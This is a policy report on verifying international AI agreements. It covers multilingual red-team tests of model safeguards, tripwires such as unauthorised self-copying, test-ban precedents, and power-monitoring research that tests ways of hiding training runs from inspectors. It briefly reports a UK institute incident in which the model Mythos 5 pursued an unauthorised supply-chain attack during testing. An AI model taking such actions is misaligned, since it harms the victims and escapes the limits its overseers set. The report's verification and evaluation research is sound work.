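Singapore led the second exercise, in which teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to make the models violate privacy or copyright, assist with crimes or ignore their safeguards. Humans and AI models both graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI graders were more reliable in some languages than in others. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore be unsafe in other languages.

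In the third exercise, in 2025, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, while Britain led tests of their hacking skills. The teams focused on how to run such tests, because an agent's success can depend on how many attempts and how much computing power it gets.

These findings are modest, but an inspectorate would face the same problem. Suppose a treaty prohibited models that could carry out a certain cyberattack. If an inspector allowed a model ten attempts and its developer allowed one, they could reach opposite conclusions. The accused state would then dispute the method as well as the result. The institutes could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing on methods beforehand.

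The network of AI institutes has no founding treaty and no right to enter a laboratory or data centre. Its members rely on open-weight models, domestic law and agreements with companies. China is not a member, although Chinese research organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the institutes abroad. The association could take part in joint tests, but it would need the Chinese government's authority to commit China to anything.

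American participation is also uncertain. The United States is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives a consulting role to the agency that contains the American testing centre. If the most important information goes to intelligence officials, the centre may have little to share with the network.

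### A body for national safety authorities

Scientists from China and the West have proposed a more ambitious version of the network. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, brings together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At their meeting in Venice in September 2024, they called for an international body that would coordinate national AI safety authorities. They repeated the call in Shanghai in July 2025.

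Under the Venice proposal, the authorities would first agree on a minimum set of precautions for every country. Developers would have to register their models and disclose information about them. Governments would also set tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response. For example, if a model proved able to copy itself to other computers without permission, its developer might have to stop training it.

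Later, the body would set standards for verifying that each country enforced its rules. States could make access to their markets depend on compliance, as in the IAIO proposal. The main difference is that the IAIO would begin by certifying countries, whereas the body the scientists propose would begin by getting regulators to work together and add verification once the methods were ready.

This proposal has an advantage over most others because Chinese and Western scientists wrote it together, though they do not speak for their governments. The body also needs national authorities with legal powers, but the American testing centre evaluates models under voluntary agreements, and the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. Unless US law changes, the American member could not make a developer register a model or comply with a tripwire.

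### The three forums against the six tests

| Test | WAICO | G7 | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to bind | A founding treaty, but no stated power to limit members' AI | Declarations only | None |
| United States and China | China only | United States only | United States only |
| Decision rule | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Consensus | Each institute decides what to join and share |
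| Technical staff | Secretariat still being set up | None of its own | Experts at national institutes, mostly in testing models |
| Speed of revision | The Council could act at its annual session | Fast if the leaders agree | Fast, since members can change methods between tests |
| Response to a breach | No stated role | Members can coordinate sanctions | None |

### From joint tests to an inspectorate

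Argentina and Brazil show how technical cooperation can turn into inspection. In 1980 they agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy, although each suspected the other might want a bomb. Later in the decade, their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants, and their experts met regularly. In 1991 the two governments signed a treaty that created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Its inspectors from each country check the other country's facilities.

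The visits helped because the experts already knew each other and had seen the facilities. But the visits did not give anyone a right of access. The treaty gave inspectors that right, after both governments had decided they wanted to reassure each other.

The institutes could follow a similar path. They could begin by testing the same model at a site in a volunteer country and agreeing on how to protect its secrets. They would also need to hire people who understand chips and networks, because testing a finished model does not show how much compute was used to train it. A treaty could then give selected staff the right to inspect declared data centres.

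Some institutes might reasonably resist this. Companies let them test unreleased models partly because the institutes give useful advice and cannot shut down a project. If the same people investigated treaty violations, companies might stop sharing more than the law required. A treaty could reduce this risk by creating a separate inspectorate that used the institutes' methods and recruited some of their staff, so that the institutes could keep advising companies.

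China's absence is harder to fix. The Chinese government would see an inspectorate that grew out of the present network of AI institutes as a group of American allies. Inviting Chinese experts to a joint test of an open-weight model would be a low-risk first step, since nobody would have to reveal secrets.

### Whether rival forums help or hinder

Separate forums could make a common agreement harder to reach. If WAICO and the network adopted different tests, a model could pass one and fail the other, and each side could claim its developers were complying. Countries could also choose the forum with the weaker rules. Poorer governments have few AI specialists, and more meetings leave them less time for each negotiation.

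But rival groups of states have negotiated arms control before. In March 1989, members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks on limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe. The treaty they signed in November 1990 set equal limits for the two groups, and each divided its allowance among its members. Inspectors then visited military sites to check the numbers. The negotiators did not have to merge the two alliances or choose one of them as the host.

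An AI agreement could use the same approach for some tasks. For example, WAICO and the network could each collect incident reports from their members in a common format and exchange the serious ones. The approach would work less well for a compute cap. Both Cold War alliances had several members with large armies, but China has most of WAICO's computing power, so talks between the two groups would largely be talks between the United States and China.

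Some countries already belong to both sides' forums. Kenya was a founding member of the network, attended the Évian summit as a partner and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. Representatives of both countries also signed September's call for control of frontier AI. Kenya and Kazakhstan could propose the same test methods and incident reports in each forum, which would be harder for American or Chinese officials.

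They would also have to offer other governments something in return. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO's promise of training and technology therefore probably appeals to many governments more than inspections do. More of them might join an agreement that combined the two, for example by giving countries access to computing power if they registered their chips.

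## The nuclear test ban: how states without weapons gained influence

A state without frontier AI developers can still influence an AI agreement if it supplies something the agreement needs, such as a way to verify it. The closest precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Sweden, Norway and Australia had no nuclear weapons, but their scientists spent two decades helping to design a network that could detect secret tests, and Australian diplomats rescued the treaty when negotiations collapsed. The treaty has still not entered into force because several nuclear-armed states have not ratified it.

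### The Group of Scientific Experts

Underground tests were the hardest to verify. A deep explosion may release no radioactivity, and the tremor it causes can look like an earthquake. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a 1958 British proposal for up to 170 seismic posts around the world. Even this network would have left some tremors unexplained. Soviet experts thought about 20 a year would need inspection, while the Americans thought about 100. The 1963 test ban exempted underground tests partly because scientists still had no satisfactory way to monitor them.

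The disarmament conference in Geneva held occasional meetings of seismologists. After the July 1973 meeting, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

The Group included scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and India. For all 20 years of its existence, a Swede chaired it and Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary, although Norway was only an observer at the conference for most of that time. The Group had to work out how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events. It did not have to settle whether they should stop testing, so it could continue while governments disagreed about that.

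In 1978 the Group proposed a network of more than 50 observatories. Each would routinely send basic measurements of every tremor it recorded, such as the arrival time and strength of the waves. If an event looked suspicious, other countries could ask for the full recording. International data centres would combine the reports and share the results. The Group then tested and revised this design in three large trials.

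| Trial | Scale | What the Group tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, three data centres | Exchanging summaries over the world weather service's communication links | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries, four data centres | Exchanging full recordings as well | Recordings improved the analysis, but the final system should have only one data centre |
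| January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end, one data centre | Running the whole system continuously | The treaty's own monitoring system took over the design and software |

The third trial's data centre, near Washington, had about 50 employees and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid. Other countries paid for most of their own stations, and some helped poorer participants.

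Treaty negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994. The conference had already decided that the negotiators would take the Group's work into account, and in March the Group presented its plan for the third trial. The negotiators based their list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on the stations in that trial. They also asked the Group to propose auxiliary stations, and accepted most of its suggestions. They had much less shared experience with the other sensing technologies, so their experts first had to agree on what these technologies could detect.

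### What Norway contributed

Norway's geology is good for recording tremors from the former Soviet test sites. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large array of seismometers in Norway, with a computer combining their signals to pick out weak tremors. The research institute NORSAR began operating the array in 1970. Three NORSAR scientists, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, tell the institute's history in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. Their account is informed but not detached, because they took part in much of what they describe.

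In 1976 the United States decided to shrink the array from 22 clusters of instruments to seven. NORSAR borrowed some of the remaining equipment to test a much smaller design, which at first had six sensors within about two kilometres. The order in which a wave reached the sensors showed its direction, and the delay between fast and slow waves showed the distance to its source. At typical speeds of 8 and 3.5 kilometres a second, a delay of about 160 seconds means the source was roughly 1,000 kilometres away.

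This small array's estimates differed from those of the whole Nordic network by a median of 30 kilometres, and the network's own estimates could be wrong by 10 to 30 kilometres or more. Finland and Germany later built similar arrays. NORSAR also developed a method to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. It laid a grid over the map and checked how many signals would fit an event at each point, whereas older software guessed a location and then searched for matching signals. The data centre in the third trial used a global version of NORSAR's method.

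Another NORSAR method estimated the largest explosion that could have gone undetected at a test site. This lets inspectors rule out a large violation without explaining every small signal, as compute accounting does.

NORSAR's measurements also helped to calm a dispute between the superpowers. The United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests that the two countries had agreed in 1974. In 1988 they set off explosions of similar size, one in each country, to compare measurement methods. One Norwegian array recorded a magnitude of 6.9 for the Soviet explosion and 5.1 for the American one, a gap due mainly to differences in geology. Another NORSAR method, which used a different type of seismic wave, gave a result consistent with the limit. Measurements that the two governments took at the test sites also helped to calm the dispute.

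### The monitoring network

The International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. It uses four technologies:

| Technology | Planned stations | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low for people to hear |
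| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |

The CTBTO, which runs the network from Vienna, had 301 of the 321 stations in place by June 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). The network has 89 host countries, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. Some of the remaining gaps are political. India refused to let the treaty list any stations on its territory, so four entries in the final text read only "to be determined".

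Norway hosts six stations, and its large array was the first in the network to be certified, in 2000. Australia hosts 21 facilities, the third most of any country, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. Australia's facilities cover remote parts of the Indian and Southern Oceans and Antarctica, where few other countries could host them.

The data centre gives member states the raw data and its own analysis. It can filter out events that look natural, but it leaves member states to decide whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. In the nuclear safeguards system, by contrast, the IAEA's staff assess the evidence before its Board votes. The test-ban arrangement gives more influence to countries with their own experts. NORSAR, for example, sends the Norwegian government more detailed assessments than the data centre is allowed to provide. A country without seismologists has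 the same data but may have to trust another government's interpretation.

### How Australia got around India's objection

By August 1996 the negotiators had a text that all five recognised nuclear powers supported. India objected that it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and therefore restricted countries without nuclear weapons while the five kept theirs. It also opposed a rule that the treaty could not enter into force until India ratified it. Iran opposed the text too. The Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, and India blocked both the text and a proposal to send it to the UN General Assembly.

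India's scientists had attended the Group's first session 20 years earlier, and in 1954 its prime minister had been the first leader to call for a halt to testing. India still did not join the agreement. It objected to the terms on who could keep nuclear weapons, and better monitoring could not resolve that objection.

Australia asked the Assembly, where India had no veto, to take up the treaty directly. Belgium had put the text on record in Geneva as a national paper, and Australia then attached the same text to a draft resolution. In a briefing published by the United Nations (1996), the Australian ambassador Richard Butler said he did not want to reopen the text because that might undo the compromise. He also said the treaty would be just as binding, because the Assembly would have had to adopt it anyway.

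Australia gathered well over 100 co-sponsors in less than three weeks. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions and 19 members not voting, according to the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Two weeks later, 71 states, including all five recognised nuclear powers, signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature.

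Australia's success depended on having a finished text and the support of the nuclear powers. AI negotiators could use the same route if one country blocked a text that the United States and China both wanted. This route would be less useful if either of those governments objected.

### Why the treaty is still not in force

At first, many delegations expected the test-ban treaty to take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But in 1996 that convention was approaching the 65 ratifications it needed without the United States or Russia, which had the largest stockpiles. The test-ban negotiators wanted to avoid this, and to include countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan without singling them out. They therefore required ratification by every member of the negotiating conference that the IAEA listed as having nuclear reactors. Forty-four countries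 met this condition, and any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

Nine of the 44 ratifications required for entry into force are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the total to 179 states but did not bring the treaty closer to entry into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

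The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Some senators doubted that the monitoring network would detect small secret tests, and others thought the United States might need to test its own weapons again. No station had been certified when they voted. The network has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again, so better verification has not been enough to win American ratification.

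The treaty provides for conferences at which supporters look for ways to speed up ratification. The fourteenth took place in 2025. They can put pressure on the countries whose ratification is still needed, but they cannot change that requirement or bring the treaty into force without those countries.

### What the monitoring body does in the meantime

A Preparatory Commission for the future treaty organisation has been building and operating the network since 1997. The stations send data continuously, and the Commission shares the results with states that have signed the treaty. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It also supplied useful data on the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011.

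When Norway's parliament approved ratification in 1999, it told the government to act as if the treaty were already in force. Other supporters have also continued to fund and host monitoring stations. But some signatories do not pay reliably, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring work.

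The Commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, so it can only rehearse them. It chose Namibia to host its full-scale exercise in 2026. Even once the treaty is in force, an inspection would need 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council. This gives the accused state more protection than it would have against a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

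Without inspections, accusations of secret testing are hard to check. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both denied. A distant seismometer may miss a very small explosion, and nobody can use the treaty to send inspectors to the site.

### Checking a warhead without revealing its design

Norway later helped study how to examine a secret object without learning its secrets, a problem closer to that of inspecting a data centre. In 2007 British and Norwegian government scientists began a project on verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and forbids Norway from seeking such help. The inspectors therefore had to get evidence that a container held a warhead's nuclear material without seeing how the warhead was built.

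The two countries developed an instrument that measured radiation from a sealed container and compared the result with an agreed standard. An "information barrier" kept the detailed measurements inside the instrument, so the operator saw only a green or red light. Both countries worked on the design because the inspectors had to trust that the light was accurate and the owner had to trust that the instrument was not recording secrets.

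In June 2009, Britain and Norway tried out a complete inspection in Norway. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium. The inspectors used seals, tags and cameras to follow the containers through the mock dismantlement. Swapping roles helped each side understand what the other would worry about, and using cobalt meant nobody had to reveal a real weapon.

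A green light could show that a container held the right kind of material, but it could not prove that the material had come from a genuine warhead, so inspectors would still need a reliable way to identify the object at the start. No treaty has yet used the method to verify the dismantlement of real warheads. Sweden and the United States later joined Britain and Norway in a partnership that held another exercise in Britain in 2017.

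The neutral data centre proposed for AI would work on a similar principle. Trial inspections in volunteer countries could also copy the role-playing, with a harmless model standing in for a valuable one.

### What these countries gained

The countries without nuclear weapons influenced the treaty's text most directly through its technical details. Late in 1995, for example, China asked for another hydroacoustic station north of Norway, and Russia refused. Norway's delegates suggested a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could also pick up waves from the ocean, and China and Russia both accepted. Norway could solve the problem because its delegates knew what the instruments could do and the country had a suitable island.

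States without nuclear weapons also gained access to monitoring data. Before the network existed, a small country often had to rely on what a nuclear power chose to disclose about a distant test. Signatories can now obtain the data themselves, although they still need experts to interpret it.

Technical work also led to influential posts. Swedes and Norwegians ran the Group, and NORSAR's scientists went on to lead tasks in the Commission's working group on verification. Robert Floyd, who now heads the Commission, previously ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office. People in these posts can set agendas and draft procedures, but they cannot order governments to ratify the treaty.

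The gain in reputation is harder to measure. The Lowy Institute argues that Australia's investment brought it political standing, and Norway's prime minister took pride in the recognition her country received in 1996. But the Institute is arguing for Australian investment in AI verification, and the test ban was only one of many things that shaped each country's reputation.

Norway's influence also depended on American money. In the mid-1990s, when the United States prepared to reduce its support, NORSAR asked the Norwegian government for ten million kroner a year, and the government refused. NORSAR survived partly by winning a smaller contract for work on nuclear safety near Norway's northern border. A government that wants influence through verification has to pay for the experts in years when no treaty seems likely.

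None of this gave Norway, Sweden or Australia power over the nuclear states' decisions to ratify. Even the decision to begin negotiations owed more to the end of the Cold War than to the Group's technical progress. But the Group's work saved time once the major powers were ready. The negotiators finished the treaty in about two and a half years, with an elaborate verification system that already existed largely in prototype.

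### How far the comparison with AI goes

A nuclear explosion sends waves across borders, so Norway could record Soviet tests without Soviet permission. A training run produces no comparable signal, so a country that wants to check a run will usually need access to equipment on another country's territory. Hosting sensors at home would therefore give a middle power less influence over an AI agreement than it gave Norway or Australia over the test ban.

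The Group could also practise on earthquakes, which occur constantly. Soviet and American scientists could compare their recordings without revealing how either country built weapons. AI inspectors would need to practise on the activity inside data centres, much of which is commercially valuable. The mock warhead inspection may therefore be a better model than the seismic trials.

The nuclear powers were also giving up less than AI developers would under a cap on training. Countries had already carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and the powers that signed could keep their existing weapons. A training cap would restrict an activity from which companies expect large profits.

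Countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, although the test ban treaty is not in force. Monitoring and political pressure may therefore work without a treaty in force, but the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing before the treaty was adopted, so it is hard to know how much the treaty contributed. Frontier AI developers have made no similar collective halt that an agreement could preserve.

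The Group also had more time than AI negotiators probably have. It began in 1976, when seismologists exchanged readings by telex, and the treaty was ready 20 years later. The Group's basic design survived the change to satellite links because underground explosions still produced the same kinds of waves. AI developers may change how they train models before inspectors have finished testing a verification method.

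## States that offer to help verify AI agreements

If inspectors need years to test a verification method, someone has to start testing before the United States and China want an agreement. Governments without frontier laboratories have a reason to do this, because otherwise they may have little say in what the two countries decide.

These governments could supply what the United States and China need but do not trust each other to provide. American officials would suspect a back door in a Chinese power meter, and Chinese officials would suspect an American inspector of spying. A third country could design the meter, lend a data centre for trials, train inspectors, evaluate models or draft technical standards. Its experts would then help settle the details of an agreement, as Norway's did with the nuclear test ban. But the offer is valuable only if both countries trust the third more than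 they trust each other and can't easily do the work themselves.

### Australia's case

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued in September 2026 that Australia should help verify AI agreements. Inspectors from a country with frontier laboratories might go easy on their own companies or use a visit to learn a rival's methods. Australia's models are far behind the frontier, so it has no leading laboratory to favour and could make little use of a rival's secrets.

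However, Australia could pass those secrets to the United States, its ally and intelligence partner. The Institute accepts that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to trust Australia equally, but still thinks Australia could contribute to a multilateral inspection body. China might disagree, and it could refuse Australian inspectors just as states that accept nuclear inspections can reject individual inspectors. Iran did this in 2023, when it withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. China would have less reason to refuse an instrument designed in Australia, because Chinese engineers could take it apart and build their own copy. Australia would probably gain more influence through its methods than through its inspectors.

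A country without frontier laboratories has few people who have trained a frontier model. This matters less for verification methods that rely on physics and engineering, such as measuring electricity use.

Australia already has some of the institutions it would need to help verify AI agreements. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) handles the country's nuclear and chemical verification duties and researches new techniques with universities and national science agencies. The Australian AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025, has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, which is less than the small American testing centre receives. The institute advises the government without the backing of any AI-specific law. Anthropic has agreed to conduct joint safety evaluations with the institute under a memorandum with the Australian government.

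The remit of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) does not cover AI, Australia's AI Safety Institute has no explicit mandate for verification, and nothing connects the two. The Lowy Institute wants the government to fund a verification research programme that the two bodies would plan together and open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. It also suggests voluntary trials in which operators of some of Australia's 160 data centres would install instruments and give researchers access. Another 90 are in development, and their builders could include the instruments from the start.

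### Detecting training from electricity use

The Lowy Institute gives power monitoring as its main example of a method to test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also lists power measurements as one way to check how chips are being used.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports the experiment that the Lowy Institute cites. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. A chip can also report its own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads those reports and could forge them. An inspector's probe avoids this problem.

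Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight language models, carried out 24 kinds of non-AI work, or sat idle. Their software learned from recordings of some of the models and then classified recordings of others. It distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out because each step ends by updating the model's weights, which draws less power than the rest of the step. This update does not happen when a chip is only answering users' requests.

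They then made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. To see how the software would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they tested it on each one after letting it learn only from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises. For the remaining one, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

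These are good results for a single chip, but the models had only 4 to 21 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether the software would work as well on other hardware. The probe also has to be inside the operator's building, probably with inspectors on site continuously. A run at the cap in the earlier example would need about 29,000 H100 chips. Inspectors could put probes on a random sample, since a run that used most of the site's chips would show up on most of the sample.

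A meter on the power supply of the whole building would be easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power data. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so the researchers used a sonar technique for tracking a changing signal. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

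A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would give inspectors about three false alarms a day at every innocent site. They would do better to judge a whole day's data at once. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors monitored all 160 Australian data centres every day at that rate, they would have to investigate a false alarm about once every six days.

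Hiding a training run would also require more compute. In small training experiments, the disguise that worked increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If this held for frontier models, a developer that could otherwise use 29,000 H100s would need between 56,000 and 106,000 to finish in the same time, and would have to obtain the extra chips without them appearing in the registry.

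*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have begun to provide such rates, but only with simulated data, and other machines with a similar rhythm of power use could also cause false alarms. Their method also does not count operations, so it could not show by itself that a training run had exceeded a cap. It would be more useful for checking an operator's log. In the earlier example, the operator attributed 50 million chip-hours to answering users' requests, and a training rhythm during those hours would show that part of the log was probably false.

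Power monitoring is much less useful for finding secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, to a power company, a 10-megawatt data centre looks much like other large users of electricity. A government could also refuse to share the company's records, or the site could generate its own power.

Australia could help most by providing real data, which is lacking. Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne, and the country has many sites where researchers could make recordings. In a realistic trial, one team would run a mix of jobs in a working data centre and try to hide the training of a harmless public model among them. A second team would see only the meter readings and try to identify when training took place. Teams from other countries, including China, could repeat the trial with their own meters.

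### Britain's testing institute

Britain has more to offer in testing the models themselves. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the UK AI Security Institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The institute was founded in 2023, and in 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

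The AI Security Institute also gives away much of its testing software, along with a guide for organisations that want to build a similar institute. This saves other governments time and money and gives Britain some influence over how they test. In November 2026, 10 Downing Street offered the institute's expertise to other countries directly.

Testing dangerous models is itself risky, so a state that offers to host evaluators also has to convince other countries that it can contain the models it tests. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an inquiry into an incident in its own testing, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on).

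The AI Security Institute is also trying to shape technical standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help establish good practice that could later become formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The institute had apparently not published its proposed international standards for the Miami summit by 4 December.

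A first draft can be influential because other governments respond to its definitions and priorities. But the institute's October plan is about how developers manage risks. An agreement between states would also need technical rules, such as how to count operations, how accurate a power meter must be and how many false alarms are acceptable. Few governments have drafted any, so Britain could have more influence by drafting them than by adding to the many existing guidelines for companies.

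The Lowy Institute's argument about having no laboratories to favour applies less well to Britain, because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London. Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, but both the United States and China could ask whether it would be as strict with DeepMind as with other laboratories.

### When the United States blocked access

The British institute depends on both developers and the US government for access to models. Its dependence on the government first became apparent in June 2026, when a US export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

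In September the British institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the institute lacked access because the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from it. NDTV Profit says Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position on the block, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph attributed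 the change to Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan attributed it to a summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was. He had good reason to be cautious, since the White House had cut off access despite the institute's expertise, and Britain had no legal right to demand it back. Australia's evaluations with Anthropic could be interrupted in the same way.

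If a treaty obliged the American government to allow access, a refusal would be a breach that other members could act on. Under a voluntary arrangement, a refusal has no legal consequences, and outsiders may not learn the reason for it.

Power monitoring has an advantage because Australia can develop and test meters at home without American approval. But Australia would still need permission to install them where most frontier training takes place.

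### Who pays for verification research

Some public money has gone into ways of verifying how AI chips are used. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2025 report, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, on hardware that could prove a chip was following agreed rules. Their experiment used a chip hosted by the engineering company Amodo Design and had support from Pivotal Research, a private research organisation.

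Other governments fund related work. Canada launched an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore assigned the same role to its Digital Trust Centre, which it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. The centre's research includes ways to analyse data without exposing them, which inspectors would need to do in a neutral data centre. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi cited the expertise of Japan's institute when nine governments agreed the Paris declaration.

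AI safety research does not necessarily help verify agreements. In February 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute announced grants for 60 projects on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Such research could make an agreement less necessary, but it would not show whether a government was complying with one.

The United States could also do more of the work itself. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that it speed up development of verification technology so that parties that distrust each other can make agreements. American researchers have easier access to frontier developers and could probably attract more money. But China would be reluctant to rely on equipment that only Americans had designed and tested, so other countries would still have a role.

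### Whether expertise brings influence

Many analysts think middle powers need more than expertise. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe four scenarios based on whether frontier AI advances quickly or slowly and whether the best systems are far ahead of cheap alternatives or close to them. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the ability and a reason to restrict access to the best models. Some middle powers may then do best to control something that American developers need. They think such leverage in the supply chain would be valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where the risks to middle powers are greatest.

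Verification expertise would also be more valuable if the gap between the best models and cheap ones were small. Many more countries could then build dangerous systems, and an agreement would need trained inspectors and standard instruments in far more places. If a few companies were far ahead, the United States and China could watch them with little outside help.

Brookings, another American think tank, also emphasises material strength. It says that Europe, Japan and South Korea should combine their industrial skills, data and government purchasing power. It calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". This criticism applies to the British institute, which is very good at testing models but does not control them. Narayan seems to agree, since LBC reports that he wanted Britain to develop more technology itself to have a greater say.

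BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a private meeting of Canadian officials and researchers in Ottawa in June 2026. One policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada did not have the right chips. The adviser proposed a coalition of middle powers that could obtain them. Another participant said that employees of American AI companies did not trust their own government on the subject and so wanted middle powers to act. Those employees could advise a verification body or act as whistleblowers, but they cannot make the United States join an agreement.

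A coalition of middle powers might also face American pressure. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to governments that had signed a US statement on AI. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is unclear whether the letter was sent. Its immediate target was China's WAICO, but the wording was broad enough to cover an independent verification body. Brookings also warns that the United States could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips. Such conditions could affect projects like Japan's new Noetra, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

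Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, argues that the current politics of AI make international coordination close to impossible, and that governments should plan how they would cooperate after a crisis. This may strengthen the case for verification research. A crisis could make the United States and China want an agreement quickly, and they would be more likely to use methods that engineers had already tested. The scientists who worked on the nuclear test ban were similarly ready when the Cold War ended.

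Later Chatham House articles give Britain a larger role. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that Britain could coordinate middle powers while leading on AI security. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead but needs the support of the United States and China.

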